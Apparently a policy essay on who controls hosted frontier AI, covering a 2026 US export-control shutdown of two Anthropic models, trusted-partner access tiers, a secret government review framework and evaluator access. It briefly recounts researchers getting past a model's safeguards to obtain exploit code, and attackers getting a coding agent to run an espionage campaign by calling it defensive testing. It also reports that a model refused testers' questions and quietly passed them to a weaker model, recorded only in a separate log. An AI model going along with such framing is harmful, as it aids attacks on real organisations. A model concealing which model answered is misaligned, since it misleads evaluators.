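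A hosted AI provider can see its customers' requests and cut off their access, even before a government gets involved. Both powers grow with the number of users. From the requests of ten companies, a provider can learn something about those companies, but with a million it can learn what whole industries are working on. Each new customer who builds work around the model adds to the harm a shutdown would do. Revenue from all these customers also helps pay for a successor that rivals may struggle to match.

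The comparison with SWIFT is limited, because a bank gains little from a messaging service that no other bank uses, whereas a programmer can switch to another AI model on her own. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary commodity markets that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network. Hosted AI lies somewhere between SWIFT and such a market. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to AI but describes the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The power of the hub's owner therefore depends on how good the other products are and how hard it is to switch to them.

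### A simple measure of dependence

One can put this into a formula. If a service disappears, a customer's loss in the first year is

L = V − F + C

where V is the yearly value of the service to that customer, F is the yearly value of the best fallback, and C is the one-off cost of switching. V and F are what remains after paying the bill, so a cheaper fallback is worth more. The numbers below are invented.

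| Situation | Service (V) | Best fallback (F) | Switching (C) | First-year loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Better fallback | 100 | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Easier switching | 100 | 70 | 5 | 35 |
| The best fallback disappears too | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In the starting case, the loss falls to 30 a year once the customer has paid for the switch. The formula applies only if the fallback is worth more than the cost of switching to it. Otherwise the customer is better off doing without the fallback for the year and losing 100.

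L is also roughly the most a customer would give up, in money or by accepting worse terms, to prevent a withdrawal, so it measures both the customer's exposure and the provider's power over that customer. If ten thousand customers each stand to lose 50, one decision can make them lose 500,000 together. The provider is restrained by the fees it would lose, but a government that orders the withdrawal doesn't lose those fees.

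When an interruption is short, a customer can lose less by waiting than by switching. Suppose the service in the starting case is down for 19 days. A customer who waits loses 100 × 19/365, or about 5, while one who switches immediately loses about 22, nearly all of it the cost of switching. Switching is better only if the interruption lasts longer than C/F years, which is about 104 days here. Customers have to choose on the first day, when they don't know how long the interruption will last.

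### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

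On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two Anthropic models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

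Lutnick hadn't ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody within hours. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

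The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later found that every model it tested, including weaker ones that were already public, could produce the same exploit.

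Anthropic was testing its own defence, so those results warrant some caution. But the government published no evidence of its own. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his field believed the order had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If Anthropic and Stamos are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere.

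Amazon's role is awkward because it supplied the finding that led to the shutdown, and Anthropic depends on Amazon as a major investor and a provider of rented computing power. Supplying the finding may have been responsible, since somebody has to report a weakness.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. He made no exemption for Fable, so for a few days selected American organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use the safer one. The same day, OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers.

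The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. 9to5Mac reports that, under the terms, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to some future models and significant computing power for testing and research. So the government used its power to cut off access and gained more information about how people misuse the models. These may well be sensible safety measures, but Fable's users had no part in negotiating them.

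### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

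*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several ways the order departed from past practice. Earlier AI rules had covered chips and, briefly, model weights, but the department had never applied export controls to a model itself. The order also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally wasn't one. Finally, the order covered every foreign person in the world, while the rules on military intelligence concern particular countries.

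The order was not obviously unlawful, however. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the authority plausible and says much depends on what the government meant to control. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers. Controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. The model's output might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, and the government would have to show that the filters don't work.

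An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any controlled items they might help produce, which weakens the argument from output. Congress also seems to have doubted that the department had this power, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access.

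Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. But lawsuits are slow and the order took effect within hours, so whether it would survive in court made little difference to customers on 12 June.

The order came with no published standards. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. Some people therefore suspected a vendetta, though this is unproven. Without standards, outsiders can't tell a vendetta from a hasty response to a real danger. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States already had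 jurisdiction over the hub, and its export law gave it enough institutional capacity to close it.

### Foreign reactions and the example of Galileo

Foreign governments learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight because of a letter between an American official and an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. *Dependence Day*, by France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, treats the episode as a wake-up call for Europe. At the G7 summit in June, governments tried to renegotiate a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced AI, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*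 (2026).

A scheme like that would give allies more access but wouldn't change who decides whether to withdraw it. Satellite navigation shows why some of them may want more. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led others to develop their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo, China created BeiDou and Russia brought its older GLONASS system back into use, and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. European governments wanted satellites that Washington couldn't switch off, even though they had been American allies for decades and could use GPS.

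They have more reason to worry about AI than about GPS, since the June shutdown happened. The provider can also observe much more. A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the operator can't tell who is using the system, but the provider of a hosted model receives the full text of every request.

Copying Galileo would be harder, however. Navigation satellites remain useful for years, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading AI model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. After three years at that rate, training a leading model would cost 8 to 43 times as much. They think most states could realistically control where a model runs and what happens to their data, but couldn't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

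The American government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, but researchers published the methods, people copied the programs, and by 2000 it had dismantled most of the controls. Hosted AI is easier to control because users never receive a copy. But restricting it may push customers towards models that they can copy. Niels Provos, who has led security teams at Google and Stripe, predicted this in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, saying that the order encouraged companies everywhere to use cheaper Chinese models.

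The Peterson Institute for International Economics, in an analysis that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, similarly argues that ad hoc American controls could help China. But China can restrict its companies' future models too. A country that keeps Chinese models as a backup in case Washington restricts American ones could find that Beijing has changed its policy, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

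### What central control is good for

The same powers let a provider stop crimes. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The attackers got the model to carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work by presenting it as defensive security testing. Anthropic could see what they were doing because the agent depended on a hosted model, whereas no provider would have been monitoring a private copy.

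A provider can also repair a fault for every customer at once. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to Amazon's finding, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Customers didn't need to install anything, so they all got the fix at the same time, along with the extra false alarms it causes. With ordinary software, a careless customer may leave a known hole open for years by not installing the fix.

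These benefits are a good reason to let providers keep logs and close accounts, but a weaker reason to let them change the model secretly. The provider could have blocked the spies and still told honest customers about every limit on their use. Anthropic's reversal over AI research suggests that such disclosure is practical.

### How easily customers can leave

Competition is the usual check on a seller that treats people badly. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can go to OpenAI or Google, or to a cheaper model. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a less powerful Chinese model (Gordon, 2026). The cheaper model limits what Anthropic can charge customers whose work V4 Pro can do, though the price difference doesn't show that frontier prices are falling.

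Most customers haven't moved despite low prices. Closed models still had about 80% of usage in the research that Brookings cites. Some customers may think the remaining difference in quality is worth the money. Others may have built their tools around one model, like the developers who faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 endpoints. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses that had built Fable into their production systems stopped in the middle of tasks during the June shutdown.

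There is little evidence that the shutdown itself made customers leave. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American enterprises were talking about open models, and CEPA, a policy institute, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, but neither reported how many customers moved. The measure of dependence suggests that many had little reason to leave, because Anthropic's older models remained available through the same service, switching to one would probably have taken little effort, and the interruption ended after 19 days. A longer shutdown that covered all of a company's models would reveal much more about whether customers switch providers.

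The value of a fallback also depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the flaws.

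If the American models are worth 100, Kimi K3 would be worth about 60 measured by steps reached, about 15 by completed attacks, and nothing by the most serious exploits. With a switching cost of 20, a customer who had to switch to Kimi K3 would lose 60 by the first measure. By either of the other two, the customer would do better to use no model than to switch. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. The gap is probably smaller still for routine office work.

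OpenAI was the obvious alternative to Anthropic in June, but it was limiting its own newest model at the US government's request. A customer worried about government intervention needs a model that Washington can't order a provider to switch off. Fortune notes that the most capable open models all came from Chinese companies, and that the US government might still forbid American firms from using them.

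## Tiered access and the choice of trusted users

Under tiered access, different users get different capabilities, depending on who they are, what they need and how much they are trusted. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it offered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners. Models in the upper tiers usually stay on the provider's servers, so the provider keeps all the power it has over ordinary customers and also chooses who gets the best version. During 2026 the US government took over some of those decisions.

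### From application to cut-off

Suppose a small firm maintains email software that thousands of organisations run, and it wants to use a model to find flaws in that software. The model's developer first has to classify what the model can do. It might let everybody ask how a piece of code works, let anyone with a verified identity look for flaws, and let only a short list of users write working exploits. Then it checks that the firm exists, that the applicant works there and that the firm maintains the software. Next it matches the firm to a capability, for example by letting it test exploits only against its own code. The developer logs what the firm does and revokes access if the requests start to concern a bank's network.

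Verification is probably the weakest step, because documents prove identity much better than they prove intentions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants mean harm, and screening catches 95 of them but also rejects 10% of the honest applicants, perhaps because they lack the paperwork. The upper tier then has 8,910 honest members and five dangerous ones, and 990 honest applicants are denied access. That may be acceptable if the provider can spot the five from their logs before they do much harm, but it is not acceptable for a tool that can do all its damage in a single use.

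In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed what he called "structured access", in which users reach a model only through an interface that its developer controls. The debate at the time was mostly about whether to publish a model or keep it secret. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarize the purpose of structured access as letting the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Most hosted AI now works this way. Tiering adds a decision about how much access each user gets, which Toh and Jain don't want to leave to the developer.

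### Defenders first

Forethought wants defenders to get cyber capabilities first. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can't exploit that flaw even with a better model, so a short head start can have a lasting benefit.

Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could scan their own software. The first partners included Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is about 200 per partner in under seven weeks. Anthropic added that finding flaws had become the easy part, and that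 progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

On 2 June Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 and reports that the added organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Some were companies and nonprofits that write code many other programs depend on.

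Anthropic has described its admission criteria only in outline. It chose organisations based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that new members had to meet the company's security requirements before joining. This requirement is sensible, because someone who broke into a poorly secured member's systems could use the model too, but it favours organisations that are already well protected. Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't check how it applied either criterion.

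OpenAI has a similar consortium for its own cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. In both cases the company chose the members, which often included its major business customers.

### How the government joined the choice

Officials were involved with Mythos well before they had a formal role. By early May, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director had become more active on the matter, and the White House had opposed one of Anthropic's plans, according to Claims Journal (2026). Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating, partly to get defensive tools to defenders sooner and partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Anthropic mentioned weeks of collaboration with the US government when it expanded Glasswing on 2 June.

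President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends government networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to select those partners.

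Under the order, the government therefore gets access to a model first, selected organisations next and the public last. The length of this process was disputed until late. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The 30 days apply only to the government's stage. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with the trusted partners.

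The order also rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, contrasts the order with the European and Chinese systems because the order relies on incentives and doesn't make public release conditional on approval.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made it harder to tell a government request from an instruction. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners at the government's request. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities that the government had vetted. The difference matters because a government that can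 strike names off a list has more power than one that only receives it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given its approval.

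In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order had called for. Its official purpose is to work with companies to find and fix software flaws. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now dictating which organisations could use the latest models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. The order's description of the clearinghouse does not include that role.

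A White House official denied it, saying that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial deserves some weight because CNBC's sources were few and anonymous. But it fits poorly with what happened in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for Mythos 5 and then exempted the partners it trusted. The government was then approving named users, whether or not the later arrangements also count as approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a transfer of power from the companies to the government.

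"Transfer" may be too simple a word, because the company still has to offer the model and nothing suggests that officials can make it accept a partner it distrusts. An applicant now probably has to satisfy both the company and the government. In the invented example, one screening refused 10% of honest applicants and missed 5% of dangerous ones. If the company and the government each screen independently at those rates and either can refuse, only 0.25% of dangerous applicants get in, but 19% of honest ones are left out. If approval by either were enough, just 1% of honest applicants would be left out, but nearly 10% of dangerous ones would get in. Requiring both approvals is therefore better for keeping attackers out, but it does nothing to protect an applicant whom either the company or the government dislikes.

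### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it on 1 August. Three days later the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to its sources, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, a model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have only limited access. If officials enforce the limit on employees, it would narrow the lead that company insiders have over everyone else, though only for a month. Axios couldn't establish who would qualify as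 a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could.

The framework leaves out open models. Smaller developers are divided over whether this helps them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They avoid a review that their larger rivals go through. But customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

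Critics on the left and right objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said nobody could regulate such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules (Fortune (2026)). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that a few large companies would know the standards and could work towards them while their competitors had to guess.

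A Semafor columnist offers a milder explanation, which is that the government isn't hiding much, because methods for evaluating these models barely exist yet. That is believable for the tests but less convincing for the list of partners, since officials must have had some reason for choosing one organisation over another. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by early August roughly 100 organisations had approved access and nobody had published the criteria. It isn't clear how many of Glasswing's 200 members were among them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place on the whitelist as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, with rules that nobody outside the administration seems to know.

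In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. CBS News found the framework still unreleased on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October. It apparently remained unreleased in early December.

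Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused a review. De Mooy points out that an executive order can't create a mandatory regime by itself. The Center for American Progress, whose article on licensing Conner also wrote, replies that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The letter to Anthropic may have been a one-off response to a particular danger, in which case the threat is weaker than it looks. A developer could find out only by refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, and with hundreds of millions of customers at stake, the cautious choice is to comply.

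### Sorting users by country

A government can also sort users by nationality or location, which are easier to check than intentions. The United States tried this with the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which covered advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule let eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, buy chips with few limits. It capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, unless they or their suppliers obtained better terms. It almost completely shut out China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes.

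The rule's country tiers were a crude way to judge trustworthiness. Germany and Spain were in the top tier, while Poland and Portugal, also members of the European Union and NATO, were in the middle one. A hospital in Warsaw and an intelligence agency's front company there started under the same national cap. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on American firms and to the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries second-tier status.

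The administration promised a replacement but did not say what form it would take. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities from stricter worldwide licensing without tiers to controls aimed at places where smugglers were active. The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos then put all foreigners in a single tier, so Canadians, whose country had been among the 18 allies, lost access on the same terms as Russians.

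The Diffusion rule was crude, but a company could look up its country in it and plan around the limit. No foreign company can do that with the trusted-partner list. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access in advance, which would in effect secure them a tier by treaty. A guarantee could be worth having even if it covered only a few essential users, such as the people who defend a country's power grid.

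### Who gets in first, and at what price

Glasswing's first members were mostly very large companies, and power, water, telecoms and healthcare were poorly represented until June, about eight weeks after the start. The best defence of starting with large companies is that a few companies write the software that everybody uses. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a rural clinic gets the fix without needing access to Mythos. Large companies, unlike the clinic, also have the staff to deal with hundreds of serious flaws at once.

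The defence applies to using a model to scan software, but not to everything else a good model can do. GPT-5.6 was a general-purpose model, so its first 20 or so customers could use it for ordinary business while their competitors waited. The advantage from two weeks of early access is small, but it would be large if early access lasted six months in every round of releases. A provider could reduce the problem by limiting early access to defensive work and checking the logs, though it would have to police its best customers.

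Small organisations have a more serious complaint, which is that most of them are left out. The United States has around 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, so even if all 200 Glasswing members were American hospitals, about 97% of hospitals would not be members. Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it gives no hospital a right to those tools.

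Most hospitals probably don't need the model itself. They need their suppliers to fix the software and somebody to help install the fixes. But suppliers can't fix everything. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, many of which depend on how a hospital has set up its network. Publishing a fix can even increase the risk for a while, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. A public agency that scanned hospitals' networks and helped with repairs would do more good than 6,000 separate accounts. The order does call for wider federal cybersecurity services, which is at least a step in this direction.

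Admission can also come with conditions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns companies that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. Some disclosure is unavoidable, because a government can't vet applicants without information about them. But it could also ask for unrelated favours. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turns down the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested.

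Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone has gained a place on the list through money or favours, but such evidence would be hard to find because the members and criteria are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the US standards agency, NIST, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Two national party committees do the same work, so admitting only one under these criteria would be awkward.

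Officials may worry that published criteria would show attackers how to qualify. That worry is somewhat reasonable if applicants only have to fill in a form, but much less so if they have to run a city's water supply. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its methods of assessment classified, so a company could tell whether its product would be reviewed without learning how officials would attack it.

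### How much time a head start buys

The case for admitting some users first depends on defenders repairing things before attackers catch up. How much they repair depends on their speed. Suppose an organisation fixes half of its remaining known flaws every h weeks. After a head start of t weeks, the share still open is

0.5^(t/h)

The table compares a software company that fixes half every two weeks with a small utility that needs 26 weeks. The speeds are invented.

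| Head start | Still open at the software company | Still open at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 25% | 90% |
| 8 weeks | 6% | 81% |
| 16 weeks | 0.4% | 65% |
| 26 weeks | 0.01% | 50% |

A delay of a month or two helps the fast organisation a great deal but the slow one very little. After 16 weeks, the software company gains almost nothing from more time, while the utility still has 65% open. Halving the utility's repair time to 13 weeks would cut that figure to 43%, a bigger improvement than another two months of delay would bring at its old speed. Money for repairs may well therefore do more for small organisations than keeping the model restricted for longer, and Anthropic's remark about the bottleneck suggests that even some large organisations have too few people to do the work.

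The length of the head start depends on rivals, which neither Anthropic nor the US government controls. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, about 16 weeks after Anthropic introduced Mythos. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and it scored 32% on the browser-exploit benchmark, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. It completed one simulated network attack in ten but none of the most serious exploits, so after about 16 weeks the defenders had lost part of their lead on network attacks but still had a large lead on the hardest exploits.

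The order gives the government access before the other partners, which uses up some of this time. If attackers get a comparable model 16 weeks after a developer finishes one, a full 30-day review takes about a quarter of the defenders' lead. The 90 days in the May draft would have taken four-fifths. According to *The Gate With No Test Suite*, a post on sacredloopjason's personal blog, OpenAI complained that the review process kept its most powerful tools from cyber defenders, among others. The government has its own systems to defend, and a review may find a danger that the developer missed. Both are reasons to give the most important defenders access during the review instead of after it.

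Temporary restrictions may also become lasting ones. The restricted stage of GPT-5.6 ended in about two weeks, which is good evidence against assuming that they will. With Mythos, the public waited about two months for Fable 5, and the less restricted model remained available only to the partners. A lasting restriction may be right for some abilities, and would be easier to defend for designing pathogens than for reading code.

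De Mooy worries that informal discretion could become the permanent system without anyone deciding that it should. She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Whoever wants the restriction to continue would then have to justify it. For this to work here, the deadline would have to cover the trusted-partner stage as well as the government's 30 days.

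### A three-tier alternative

Toh and Jain, who work with the SAFE AI Foundation, published their proposal in September 2026. They would take the sorting of models and users away from developers and give it to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Their three tiers are these:

| Tier | Purpose | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited models | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Open |
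| 2. Exploration | Research, development and business use below the frontier | Identified users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full logging | Never public |

Four ratings determine a model's tier. Capability comes first, which evaluators would estimate from training compute, benchmark scores and tests of dangerous abilities. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. The rating for domain is higher for fields such as biological design and critical infrastructure. Finally there is the use that the developer declares, together with the evidence that the system is safe. Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

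T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. A model with modest capabilities that designs proteins could fall into Tier 3 because of its field alone.

Taking the highest rating makes it unlikely that a dangerous model will be placed in too low a tier, since every rating would have to be too low. But it also puts more harmless models in higher tiers. If each of the four ratings had an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting a Tier 2 model in Tier 3, the model would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending up there. The autonomy rating could have the largest effect in practice. Toh and Jain assign level 3 to a system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own, which pushes it towards Tier 3 even if its capability is moderate. Many ordinary coding agents could fit that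 description, so a small business might have to pass vetting to keep using one.

The proposal also has a formula for how widely people may use a model. It allows narrower access as capability, autonomy and the stakes of the field rise, and wider access as demonstrated safety increases. The formula gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it couldn't settle a dispute between a developer and a regulator.

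It is also unclear how the boundaries would move. If Tier 3 means the models nearest the frontier at any time, a model drops to Tier 2 once better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. If the boundary is a fixed level of capability, nearly every useful model may eventually end up in Tier 3, leaving most people with tools that look more outdated each year. The rules themselves would then make a supposedly temporary restriction permanent. A sensible body would probably lower a model's tier when defences had improved enough, for example after most organisations had fixed the flaws the model could find, but the proposal has no procedure for doing so.

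Toh and Jain handle openness better than the US framework does. They want the responsible body to publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access, and they would keep models for education freely available. They compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. But the task force doesn't decide who may go online, and a body that decided who could use the best AI would face far more pressure from companies and governments.

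They also concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers will limit the harm. A broad Tier 2 helps people get work done, but it wouldn't let them match or check a Tier 3 user. Forethought wants several holders to provide that protection. Two hundred vetted organisations could do so only if no single decision could cut them all off, but the June shutdown cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, along with everyone else.

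The Federation of American Scientists criticises the US framework because the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Toh and Jain's independent body would have much the same flaw, since it would both define the tiers and govern access to them. For the NSA, the federation proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers assess models against the standard before officials decide. An international access body could use outside assessors too, if its members could agree on whom to trust.

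## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

An outside assessor needs access to a model to check whether the developer's claims about it are true, unlike the hospitals and software companies on a partner list, which want it for purposes such as protecting their own networks. The assessor's findings may embarrass the developer. Most kinds of access don't change who has control, but this kind can restrain the people who have it, because customers, courts and governments can act on what an outsider finds. However, an assessor usually needs more access than a customer gets, and the developer decides whether to provide it.

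Safety researchers are in a similar position. They study how models misbehave and how to prevent it, which takes longer than testing one model before release. Many also use the models as tools for that work.

### What a customer's account can't show

Independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 as soon as it came out. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions it refused and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its rank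 from second to 94th.

Neither score shows how well the underlying model does at science. The article argues that a score taken without the filters wouldn't settle the matter, since it would describe a model that the public can't use. That is a fair point for buyers, but the unfiltered score is more useful to somebody worried about concentration of control, because it shows what the developer's staff and chosen partners have. Measuring the gap between them and everyone else requires scores both with and without the filters.

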